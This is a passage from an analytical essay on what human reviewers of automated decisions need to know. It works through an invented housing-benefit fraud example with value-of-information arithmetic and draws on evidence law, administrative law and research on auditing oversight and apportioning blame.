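The radiologists had the image, the patient's history and the AI's prediction, and the prediction still did not help them. Tom's hiring manager could have saved his application by opening a file she already had. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam could have explained themselves, but Uber had no evidence that anyone had asked them to. These reviewers lacked different things, and so did the others. (The loan and the flat are invented examples.)

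| Case | Decision criterion | What the reviewer had | What was missing | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | Ability to repay, or profit | Score, account data | Why income fell for four months | The applicant |
| Flat at Alder | The landlord's standard for payment history | Score, its data, uploaded documents | Why the rent was late, if that matters | The applicant and her former landlord |
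| Cigna's alleged batch denials | Medical necessity | A flag that test and diagnosis did not match | The patient's symptoms and history | The patient's doctor |
| British recruiters' "red" candidates | Suitability for the job | Scores, and answers that many managers did not open | A reading of the answers | The employer |
| Uber's fraud checks | Whether the driver cheated | The software's findings, trip data | The driver's explanation | The driver |
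| Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County | Whether a child needs an investigation | Score, the call, county records | Correct input data for the score | The county, in the same records |
| Bail | Risk of a missed court date or new arrest | Scores, the facts behind them, some outside facts | Which outside facts predict misconduct | Nobody, until researchers studied past cases |
| Chest X-rays | Whether the patient has the condition | Image, history, AI prediction | How far the prediction repeated the radiologist's own reading | Nobody |

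No single remedy would have worked in every case. An explanation from the person affected would have helped the loan applicant but not the red candidates, who had already explained themselves in writing. Original records helped the screeners in Allegheny County, but the bail judges already had the facts behind the scores.

Even the system's output, which any list would include, may make little difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI aids for pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that their effect is modest or nonexistent. Judges may be ignoring useful scores, or the scores may mostly repeat what the judges already know.

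If a regulator required every reviewer to have everything in the table, the list would be far too long for a manager with 600 applications. It would still leave out whatever matters in the next case, because nobody would think to include a flooded kitchen or a closed road outside a stadium. The health-insurance lists avoid this problem because they cover a single kind of decision.

Differences between fields explain only part of the variation in what reviewers need to know. A fact can be decisive in one case and useless in another, even when the same reviewer handles both.

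### What a landlord's letter is worth

Suppose a council's system flags Leila's claim for housing benefit as fraudulent because she does not seem to live at her address. Such flags are right 60 per cent of the time. If the reviewer stops her payments, the decision gains 100 points if the claim is fraudulent and loses 100 if it is honest. Continuing them scores 0 either way. The reviewer could first ask for a letter from Leila's landlord confirming that she lives there. Half of honest claimants and 10 per cent of fraudulent ones can produce such a letter.

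Decision theorists call the expected gain from asking the value of information:

*value of X = E[max over a of E(u | X)] − max over a of E(u)*

X is what the reviewer would learn, in this case whether a letter arrives. The action is *a*, and *u* is its score in points. E is the probability-weighted average over everything she does not know. The term before the minus sign is her average score if she waits for the answer and then takes the best action given that answer. The term after it is the average score of the best action she could take now.

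Out of 100 claimants with a flag like Leila's, 60 are committing fraud and 40 are honest. Stopping all 100 payments scores an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points per claim, which is better than the 0 for paying. If the reviewer asks everyone for a letter, she will receive 26, of which 20 come from honest claimants. She should pay those 26 people, for a score of 0. The other 74 are 54 fraudulent claimants and 20 honest ones, so she should stop their payments. That gains 54 × 100 − 20 × 100 = 3,400 points, or 34 per claim across all 100, so asking for the letter is worth 34 − 20 = 14 points per claim.

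Now suppose the council buys a better system, whose flags are right 95 per cent of the time.

| | Flag right 60% of the time | Flag right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without asking | 20 | 90 |
| Chance of fraud if a letter arrives | 23% | 79% |
| Chance of fraud if none arrives | 73% | 97% |
| Best decision if a letter arrives | Pay | Stop |
| Best decision if none arrives | Stop | Stop |
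| Average score after asking | 34 | 90 |
| Value of the letter | 14 | 0 |

With the better system, a letter still makes fraud less likely, but the reviewer should stop the payments whether or not it arrives, so she gains nothing by asking for it. For this letter and these points, asking helps only if the flag is right between about 36 and 83 per cent of the time. It helps most at 50 per cent, when she has no reason to prefer either decision. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the flags are right to tell whether the letter could change her decision.

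Gross (2019), in *ECE 307*, a university course on engineering decisions, notes that no information can be worth more than perfect information. If the reviewer could find out for certain who was honest, she would average 60 points with the old system and 95 with the new one. So nothing she could learn about a claim is worth more than 40 points with the old system or 5 with the new one.

The decision criterion matters as much as the accuracy of the flag. Suppose the council raises the loss for wrongly stopping an honest tenant's benefit from 100 points to 500, because she may lose her home. With the old system, the reviewer should now pay whether or not a letter arrives, so the letter is worth nothing. With the new system, the reviewer should stop the payments unless a letter arrives, and the letter is worth 3 points. The council has changed only its view of how bad this mistake is, but the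 letter now matters in the cases where it used to be useless. Alder and Bayview had a similar disagreement about the reason for Ana's late rent.

A fact that the system has already used in full is also worth 0. Suppose the old system correctly took into account that Leila had moved twice in a year when it put the chance of fraud at 60 per cent. If the reviewer then finds the two moves in the file, the chance is still 60 per cent and the reviewer should still stop the payments. Even if the moves were the main reason for the flag, treating them as further evidence would repeat the radiologists' double counting. Checking them makes sense if the system may have recorded them wrongly, as happened with family histories in Allegheny County.

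Two facts may be useful together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose claimants can also send an electricity bill, which honest and fraudulent claimants produce at the same rates as the letter, and that within each group, having one document doesn't affect the chance of having the other. With the new system, neither document alone should persuade the reviewer to pay. But 57 per cent of the claimants who send both are honest, so she should pay them. The pair is worth only 0.3 points per claim because few people send both, but a reviewer who considered each document separately and dismissed it would never pay those claimants.

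The formula cannot give a negative value because an ideal reviewer can always disregard what she learns, but Amin and colleagues point out that real reviewers may not do so. If letters impress the reviewer so much that she pays everyone who sends one, her average under the new system falls from 90 to 83.

### Measuring what each party adds

Real reviewers seldom know percentages like these. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a way to estimate what a piece of information could add to decisions that people or AI systems already make:

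*added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)*

D stands for the decisions already made, and V for a further fact or an AI's prediction. R is the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could achieve using the information in brackets. The formula is based on the idea that any information a reviewer uses will eventually have a detectable effect on her decisions.

To apply the method, the council would collect past claims for which it is now known whether there was fraud. It would train one model to predict fraud from the reviewers' decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the landlords' letters. It would then score the decisions that would follow from each model's predictions and compare the two scores. A difference near zero would mean either that the letters are no guide to fraud or that reviewers already make full use of them or of equivalent information.

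Guo and colleagues tested the idea on 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses each and revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimates. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers renamed two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales to make them hard to interpret. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four people could understand. The researchers made the two AIs about equally accurate by adding noise to the first one's data.

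By their measure, the AI that used the disguised facts had more to add, but the practical difference was small. It reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other AI, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The difference was larger, at 6.94 points against 5.31, among people who also saw an explanation that highlighted where the AI had information they lacked. With an ordinary explanation, the first AI reduced error by 5.88 points, about the same as with no explanation.

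This is better evidence for explanations than the used-car experiment provided. But the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, so they knew there was something useful to highlight. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

Guo and colleagues also analysed an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. An AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the useful information available. People's own judgements contained about 15 per cent, rising to only about 30 per cent when they saw the AI's predictions. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions. Knowing whether someone in the video had dark skin would have added more to the AI's predictions, which suggests that people were already making more use of that feature. So even for one task, the most useful extra fact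 depended on whether a person or the AI was deciding.

Organisations often lack the records this method requires, because they seldom learn what refused borrowers or detained defendants would have done. The method also averages over many cases, so it cannot measure the value of something that happened once, like the road closure outside the stadium. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the approach, states that the method accounts for combinations of signals, such as the letter and the electricity bill, only if researchers observed those signals.

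*ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to free text by training language models to point out useful information that a decision-maker has not used. Such a model might alert an insurer's physician to the pneumonia in Ruth's nursing notes, but it could not mention the stairs to her flat if nobody had recorded them.

An organisation that makes one kind of decision thousands of times could use these measurements to write a list of facts for its reviewers. It would have to repeat them whenever the system changed, because a fact that was worth 14 points loses its value once the system fully uses it.

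### Relevance as a relation between facts

Lawyers had noticed long before that no list can capture which facts are relevant. In 1898 James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar of evidence, wrote that "The Law furnishes no test of relevancy" and relies instead on logic and general experience. Theophilopoulos and Bellengère, who quote him in an article on South African law, add that relevance depends on the combination of facts in each case and cannot easily be reduced to a single abstract theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* likewise describes judges and juries as using principles from outside the law to settle disputes of fact.

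American federal courts use the definition of relevance in Rule 401, which govinfo's *Rules of Evidence* (2011) reproduces with the drafting committee's notes. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is "of consequence in determining the action". The committee explained that "Relevancy is not an inherent characteristic of any item of evidence" and exists only as a relation between the item and something a party may properly prove. Its example is a defendant who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. The purchase may help show that he fired the shot, but it would be irrelevant in a dispute about whether he had paid his rent.

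The relation can also depend on other facts. As the committee observed, a spoken warning proves that someone had notice of a danger only if he heard it. Similarly, an empty address field means one thing if the person has a protected address and another if she skipped the question.

Rule 401 covers more evidence than the value-of-information formula does. Under the council's new system, Leila's letter would lower the chance of fraud from 95 to 79 per cent, so it would be relevant in court even though it could not change the reviewer's decision. The committee thought any stricter test would be unworkable, and quoted the remark "A brick is not a wall". A piece of evidence may help to prove a case that it could not prove alone, as with the letter and the electricity bill.

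Courts deal with the resulting excess through a separate rule, Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, including wasted time and needless repetition, substantially outweigh its value. A fact that a system has already used in full is a kind of repetition, but a reviewer may not notice this when the score and the fact appear in different parts of the screen.

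The committee also considered when lists can work. It wrote that "an enormous number of cases fall in no set pattern", but that some situations recur often enough to justify specific rules. Coverage of a knee operation is one such situation, whereas California's privacy regulations have to deal with the cases that fit no pattern.

In a note on their version of Rule 401, the North Dakota Courts state that strict legal standards cannot meaningfully govern relevance, so it is best left to the trial judge's wide discretion. A reviewer has a weaker claim to such discretion if his employer has a stake in the answer, as Alder does. He also often has to look for the evidence himself.

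### The minister who did not know where the uranium was

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public officials, comes closer to the reviewer's situation. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), Australia's High Court considered whether a minister could make a decision without taking into account a fact that his department knew but he did not.

The Aboriginal Land Commissioner held a public inquiry into a claim by traditional owners to land in the Northern Territory. The mining company Peko had found a rich uranium deposit there, in the eastern corner of a block of land, but was vague about its exact position and gave the impression that it lay in the middle. The Commissioner recommended granting only the eastern part of the block, and concluded that this would reduce the harm to Peko.

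Peko then told the minister where the deposit was. After two changes of minister, the department gave the new minister a summary of the claims awaiting a decision. The summary mentioned neither the deposit nor Peko's correction, and he approved the grant. The High Court unanimously ruled against him.

Justice Mason said that an official's decision can be challenged on this ground only if the official ignored something he was *bound* to consider. The statute determines what that is, either expressly or by implication from its subject matter, scope and purpose. Here, the statute required the Commissioner to comment on the harm that a grant might cause. The court inferred that the minister had to consider that harm, and Justice Mason added that the minister had to use the most current material available. Ignoring something too insignificant to affect the decision would not have made it invalid.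 Justice Brennan described what an official must consider as the "salient facts which gave shape and substance to the matter".

The judges had no formula, but they asked similar questions about what the decision was for and whether the missing fact could have changed it. The statute could specify harm to other people's interests as a topic, but its drafters could hardly have listed the location of one company's uranium. The health-insurance lists are similarly general, since they direct a physician to the clinical notes without mentioning pneumonia.

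The case also bears on what an organisation shows a reviewer. According to the judgment, as quoted in the case summary *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, a minister cannot read every relevant paper himself and may reasonably rely on a summary of the relevant facts. But the minister lost because the summary he relied on left out the most important fact. On this reasoning, a council could not defend a decision against Leila by saying that her landlord's letter was in another department's file and the reviewer had never seen it, at least if the statute required the council to consider where she lived.

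That condition limits the doctrine. If a statute gives an official wide discretion and implies no restrictions, he may consider any factor, and a court will not find that he had to consider a particular one. No statute defines the purpose of Alder's decision about Ana, so a court applying Justice Mason's approach would have no obvious way to tell whether the broken heating was a relevant consideration or a private dispute.

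### Facts that fairness requires a reviewer to hear

If the council uses its new system, the formula implies that it should stop Leila's payments without asking for a letter. Many people would find that unfair, even if they accepted every number in the calculation. The 95 per cent figure describes other claimants, and she has had no chance to show that she differs from them.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the principle behind this reaction individual justice. Under this principle, each case needs assessing on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. On this view, the reviewer should read Leila's letter because it concerns her, whether or not it is likely to change the result.

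The formula could accommodate this by awarding points for hearing a claimant before stopping her rent. The letter would then have some value under the new system too, but defining relevance as facts that could change the decision would still leave that value out, because it would come from the hearing itself.

On the other hand, Leila gains little from a hearing if the reviewer has already decided that nothing in the letter can matter. A real letter is more informative than the calculation assumes, because the calculation counts only whether a letter arrives. Leila's might show that the council has been checking the wrong flat number, in which case the 95 per cent would no longer apply to her. Letting people say what they think is important can be fair and also improve accuracy, because nobody has to predict what they will say.

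Individual justice can conflict with treating people alike, as Binns recognises. Half of the honest claimants cannot get a letter from their landlord, who may be ignoring them or avoiding tax. Under the old system, the reviewer would pay the 20 honest claimants who sent a letter and stop paying the 20 who could not. Asking for letters helps, because all 40 would otherwise have lost their payments, but it makes her decisions depend partly on whether each claimant's landlord cooperates. Binns also warns that individual justice may become unequal when human judgement is applied unevenly. If the council's reviewers looked closely only at certain kinds of flags, they would consider the circumstances of only some claimants.

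### Is the formula the missing definition?

One objection is that the formula works for benefits, loans and X-rays alike. A regulator could define information as relevant if its value is greater than zero, which would give reviewers the general definition that lawmakers have supposedly failed to provide.

The objection is right that relevance can be defined in general terms, as Rule 401 does, but a general definition does not produce a general list. "Taller than the building next door" is a clear description, and anyone who wants a list of such buildings still has to look at the street. The formula likewise describes a relation between a fact, a decision and what the reviewer already knows, which is why the same landlord's letter was worth 14, 3 or 0.

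A reviewer using the formula also has to estimate what a fact is worth before seeing it. He can do this by judging how useful a question would be, without guessing the answer. The loan officer can see that asking why an applicant's income fell might be useful, even if he hasn't thought of parental leave. Rough estimates are often enough, as the wide range from 36 to 83 per cent suggests.

Still, he has to think of the question and estimate reasonably well. The less skilled bail judges seem to have thought that a missing telephone number was strong evidence, and putting that belief into the formula would have confirmed their mistake. Theophilopoulos and Bellengère cite a critic, Risinger, who calls one conception of relevance a "god perspective view" because it assumes a decision-maker who has unlimited time and knows everything needed to draw accurate inferences. In Leila's case, someone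 who knew that much would have little need for the letter.

Somebody also has to set the points. California's phrase "relevant to make or change the decision" is nearly the same as the formula in ordinary language, and it did not settle the disagreement between Alder and Bayview. A regulator that adopted the formula would have to specify whether a landlord's points should include the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused. That choice is about the purpose of the decision, so more information about Ana cannot settle it.

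### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what someone must do, such as "Open the candidate's answers before rejecting her." A standard, such as "Consider all the relevant data," leaves the details to be worked out in each case. An inspector can easily check a rule, but the rule also applies to cases its author did not foresee. A standard can fit an unusual case if the person applying it has the time and inclination to think about the case.

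Suppose the council has 1,000 flagged claims, 600 from the old system and 400 from the new one, and each request for a letter loses 5 points through staff time and delay. If the council makes its reviewers ask every time, it gains 600 × 14 − 1,000 × 5 = 3,400 points. If it tells them to ask only when the letter is relevant, and they judge this perfectly, it gains 600 × (14 − 5) = 5,400. But if they are busy and ask in only half the cases where they should, the gain falls to 2,700, which is less than the council would gain by making them ask every time.

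The regulators who chose standards may therefore have been right about how varied the cases are and still have got worse results than a rule would have given them. The choice between a rule and a standard depends on how alike the cases are and how well reviewers use their discretion. It also depends on who applies the standard, because a business that saves money by treating facts as irrelevant is likely to do so often.

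Another weakness of published rules is that people adapt to them. If claimants learn that a landlord's letter is enough to keep their payments, more fraudulent claimants will get one. Under the old system, the letter becomes worthless once a third of fraudulent claimants can get one. Uber made a similar argument for keeping its fraud thresholds secret. With a standard, the reviewer can start asking for other evidence, but claimants will then find it harder to know what to send.

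### The price of finding out

The formula leaves out the burden of obtaining a fact. A letter worth 14 points is not worth requesting if the burden of the request is 15 points, and the council may have easier ways to learn the same thing, such as looking at Leila's council tax record. A reviewer can reasonably begin with the file, then consult other records he may lawfully use, and contact people only if still in doubt.

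Seeking more evidence can burden people whom the council's accounts leave out. If the reviewer writes to Leila's landlord, the landlord may learn that she receives benefits and that the council suspects her of fraud. If she has to get the letter herself, she faces embarrassment and perhaps risks losing her home. The council will ask too often if it counts only its own staff time, and too rarely if it ignores how a wrong decision would harm her.

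Data minimisation is a partial corrective because it gives the council a reason to ask only the claimants for whom a letter could change the decision. But the council has to know something about each claimant to identify those claimants, and it may have to collect more sensitive data to find out which facts are useful.

Making disclosure voluntary does not entirely solve the problem either, because the reviewer also draws a conclusion from silence. If an honest claimant sends no letter because she would rather not tell her landlord that she is on benefits, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that she is a fraud rises from 60 to 73 per cent under the old system.

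## Whether review can be adequate without a definition

Suppose an auditor visits Leila's council a year after it introduced human review of its fraud flags. The council gives the auditor the files of 1,000 reviewed claims and asks whether the reviewers had enough information. No statute lists the facts they should have considered, and the value-of-information formula covers only facts that somebody has thought of. The auditor can look at how the reviewers worked or test how good their decisions were.

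The EDPS makes a similar distinction in its 2025 paper. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person can monitor the system in substance, rather than just as a formality, and improves its decisions. Oversight is "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap, because both require better decisions. It is unclear whether the EDPS would call a review meaningful if the reviewer had every power and read the whole file but decided no better than the system would have alone. The paper ends by calling for standard metrics to assess oversight.

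### Rules about how reviewers work

Regulators who have avoided lists mostly rely on procedure. They want reviewers to record their reasons and to be able to ask for more information, hear the person affected and correct wrong data. The Dutch authority's questions, California's rule on appeals and the Platform Work Directive each include some of these measures. The ICO's *Human review*, a page of guidance on auditing AI systems, concentrates on records. The ICO wants organisations to log every override with the reasons for it, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. It also wants reviewers to be independent enough to influence senior managers, and organisations to be able to overturn the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer".

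With such records, the auditor does not need to know in advance which fact will matter. Suppose the loan officer writes: "Income low for four months. Called applicant. Parental leave, now on full pay, payslip checked. Approve." The auditor can see what made him ask, what he learned and how he checked it. If he writes "Income low for four months, refuse", she can see that he noticed the low income and did not ask about it. She can criticise him for that even though no rule mentions parental leave.

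This works only if the reviewer notices that something is missing. If the bank's screen shows average income over six months, the officer sees a low figure but no gap, and his note will look complete. Reviewers can also learn to write "all relevant information considered" in every file.

Another weakness is that reviewers may have to explain overrides more fully than confirmations. This would make confirming quicker and give the council less explanation for the decisions that might have been rubber-stamped. The council could ask for a reason in every case, or in a random sample of confirmations if that takes too long.

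The EDPS also suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions, who can either check the first reviewer's decision or decide separately, with neither knowing what the other thinks. Separate decisions make it harder for one reviewer to defer to the other, but two people who read the same incomplete file will miss the same fact. Hearing from the person affected is more likely to bring in a fact that nobody at the organisation thought of. Complaints can also reveal a pattern. If thirty claimants say that the council has the wrong flat number, the council should check its address data as well as the thirty reviews.

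### What an override rate shows

Good notes do not prove that the decisions were right. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect about results. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers used their own judgement.

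Suppose the council's reviewers override 20 of 1,000 outputs. Each output is either right or wrong, so overriding a right one creates a mistake.

| Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The override rate is the same in every row, at 20 of 1,000 cases. If the system errs in 2 per cent of cases and the reviewers override exactly those, they correct every mistake. If they override 20 other cases instead, they double the number of mistakes. If the system errs in 10 per cent of cases, they miss at least 80 mistakes however well they choose.

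Requiring more overrides would not help. If a system errs in 2 per cent of cases and a regulator requires reviewers to override 10 per cent of its outputs, they would have to override 100 of every 1,000, of which at most 20 would be wrong. They would create at least 80 mistakes, while the system without review would have made 20.

The auditor needs to know what share of the wrong outputs the reviewers overrode, and what share of the right ones. In an audit of insurance refusals, for example, a second team could thoroughly reinvestigate a random sample of claims. The ICO recommends a written test plan that sets the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and how much error the organisation will tolerate. Such checks are expensive, and for refused loans they are usually impossible.

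She could also test directly whether the reviewers lacked a particular fact. The council would supply landlords' letters in half of the claims, chosen at random, and withhold them in the rest until the reviewers had recorded a provisional decision. If decisions made with the letters were no better than those made without them, the reviewers either had enough information already or could not use the letters. The radiology experiment tested the clinical history in this way.

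Every test of results also needs a right answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. Alder would count the refusal of Ana's application as correct, but Bayview would count it as a mistake. Alder's reviewers could therefore get a perfect score on a test that Alder set.

### Planted errors and mystery shoppers

An organisation that plants errors knows the right answer because it invented the case. The EDPS gives the example of Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments into the X-ray images that security staff are screening. Staff learn at once whether they caught each one. The fictional threats also keep staff alert, since people who supervise a system that rarely fails tend to pay less attention over time. A council that planted errors only during an audit, and told its reviewers, would therefore measure them at their most attentive.

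A test that uses planted errors needs to be fairly large. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone has planted. It is easy to plant a monthly income of £240 instead of £2,400, but a reviewer who catches every misplaced digit may still never phone an applicant. An invented case can't test how well he questions applicants, because the applicant doesn't exist.

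The bank could test whether the officer looks for facts outside the application by having an actor apply for a loan with four months of low income and mention parental leave only if the officer asks. Each test would take some effort to set up.

The ICO lists "mystery shopping exercises" among its options. In its version, the organisation provides "deliberately misleading information" if the person disagrees with the AI. This may mean giving a reviewer who has overridden the system a false reason to change his mind, to see whether he gives in. The ICO claims that this ensures the reviewer's input is meaningful, which seems too strong, because a reviewer who stands firm may just be stubborn, and one who gives in may be responding sensibly to evidence he had no reason to doubt.

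### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a government body should show that its reviewers can oversee an automated system before adopting it. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe.

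Under policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green responds to each point with research. People with the power to override often use it badly, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong outputs. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

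None of the policies defines meaningful oversight. Green accepts that a standard can leave details to the context, but he thinks at least some of its components have to improve decisions. He also considers the reviewers' task unreasonable, since agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

Green's objection to the reassurance that oversight provides would hold even if reviewers did their work well. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they are not allowed to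 change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough and whether it belonged in sentencing. He also argues that an agency that expects many overrides should improve its system or stop using it.

Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. It would test this oversight first on laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would use the algorithm. It would publish the report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The agency would also keep monitoring its reviewers after adoption.

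This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. But a private landlord does not answer to a city council, so a regulator would have to take on that role. Green acknowledges that what counts as an improvement depends on the goals of the decision, so someone still has to choose the criterion. An experiment can also show that reviewers improve decisions on average without showing that anyone properly considered Leila's claim.

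Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, direct a similar criticism at anyone who promotes a system by mentioning a "human in the loop". By analogy with greenwashing, they use "humanwashing" for language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than people and gained where it was not. Better systems could therefore make human review less useful. (A combination can be worse than the AI alone and still better than the person alone, so these results do not show that the AI was no help to people.)

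Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human reviewer has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely. These are reasonable questions to ask a company that advertises its safeguards, but an organisation may have good reviewers and never have measured their effect.

### Giving the reviewer a defined role

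In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) think lawmakers go wrong earlier, by adding a person without deciding what that person is there to do. Lawmakers fall into what the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap" when they assume that combining people and machines will give them the best of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The paper distinguishes nine roles for the person, and the table applies five of them to our loan officer.

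| Role | Purpose | What the loan officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix decisions that are wrong or do not suit the case | Records, outside facts and the power to change the result |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons | Insight into how the system reached its result |
| Dignitary | Treat her as a person | Time to hear her or, on a stronger view, only to be human |
| Accountability | Make someone answerable | Power, information, judgement and time |
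| Friction | Slow the process down | Nothing beyond his normal pace |

The remaining roles are taking over when a system fails, showing that something has been done, preserving a job, and helping people use the system. One person may have several roles, and these roles can conflict. A bank might keep a loan officer because applicants want to deal with a person, even if he makes its lending less accurate.

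Once an officer's role is defined, an auditor knows what to look for, although the definition does not provide a list of relevant facts. An officer who is supposed to correct decisions needs the power to change them, while one who only explains them does not. Both need a screen that shows more than "refuse".

The danger is that organisations will choose an easy role for their reviewers. Alder could announce that its reviewer only corrects data errors, and he would then have all the information his role requires. Ana would at least know that nobody at Alder would consider her heating. Crootof and colleagues would prefer lawmakers to state the role. Failing that, regulators could require organisations to state it, scrutinise less closely those that defend their description well, and penalise those that misrepresent the role.

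They also want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine together, citing American railway rules as an example. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must give the operator adequate warning before she has to act, and timely feedback on what the system is doing and why. The display may show only necessary information and use no more than seven colours. Railway companies must record their assumptions about how people will perform so they can check them later. The council could likewise write down before the launch that "reviewers will phone the claimant when address records conflict", and the auditor could then count how often reviewers did so.

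### Who would hear Leila

If the council removed its reviewers because tests showed that they added no accuracy, Leila would have no one to tell that the council had checked the wrong flat. The experiments on X-rays, used cars and house prices could not have detected this loss, because the participants worked from fixed information and could not phone anyone. The tests that Green recommends could not detect it either unless they let staff contact people.

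Michigan's unemployment agency tried doing without reviewers. Its MIDAS system, which Crootof and colleagues describe, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. If people didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much they helped. Their error rate also partly supports Green, because a system that still falsely accuses so many people after review should not be in use. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

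Green does not want algorithms to decide alone either. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, he would have people decide, with help from an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and research shows that it improves their decisions. The objection is therefore stronger against someone who would abolish human review than against Green.

But Leila needs to be able to reach someone who can stop or reverse the decision, not necessarily to have a person look at every flag. She also needs to know what to tell them. Crootof and colleagues observe that people can tell their side only if they know the account they have to answer.

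### Who is to blame for missing information

When a reviewer confirms a harmful output, his signature makes him easy to blame. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately be held responsible if he has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Someone without these may be there to absorb blame for things he could not control, as what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge". Elish also calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because he protects the system's reputation at his own expense. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in control but with no time to act.

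After the USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel in 2017, the US Navy charged the ship's captain with homicide. He had put its unreliable navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members accidentally transfer the steering between stations. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

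Blame is harder to divide in a Detroit case, where police arrested a man because a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The city's police chief later said, "What failed was a horrible investigation", and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible because they chose to use it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. That figure was the most useful fact the detective could have had about the match, and if he knew it, he had every reason to look for other evidence.

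The same distinction applies to our loan officer. If his screen shows only the word "refuse", the bank is responsible for what he doesn't know. If the payslip is in the file and he has the afternoon free, he is responsible for not reading it. If it is in the file but his manager expects 200 decisions before lunch, the manager deserves most of the blame. As the Australian minister found, an organisation can't excuse a bad decision by showing that its reviewer was ignorant, but that doesn't make the reviewer personally at fault.

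Blame also affects how people review. The EDPS notes that reviewers may be afraid to override a system in case it later proves right. If the bank disciplines officers for approving loans that go bad but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, the safe choice for an officer is to confirm every refusal. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, organisations investigate the alerts, procedures and design the reviewer had to work with before asking why the reviewer did not prevent it.

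Lawyers who check AI-generated work face a similar problem. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a reviewer may see a tidy paragraph and an "Approve" button but not the sources the system ignored. It calls the result "scapegoat in the loop".

### Fifteen seconds per case

In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants had about 15 seconds for each answer. They preferred to check selectively, for example by looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline answers. Some picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which would be a poor way to choose which benefit claims to review.

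Fifteen seconds may be enough for some checks. A reviewer could probably spot a misplaced comma in that time, but she could not phone Leila. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload but doesn't suggest a number, and no single number would suit both tasks.

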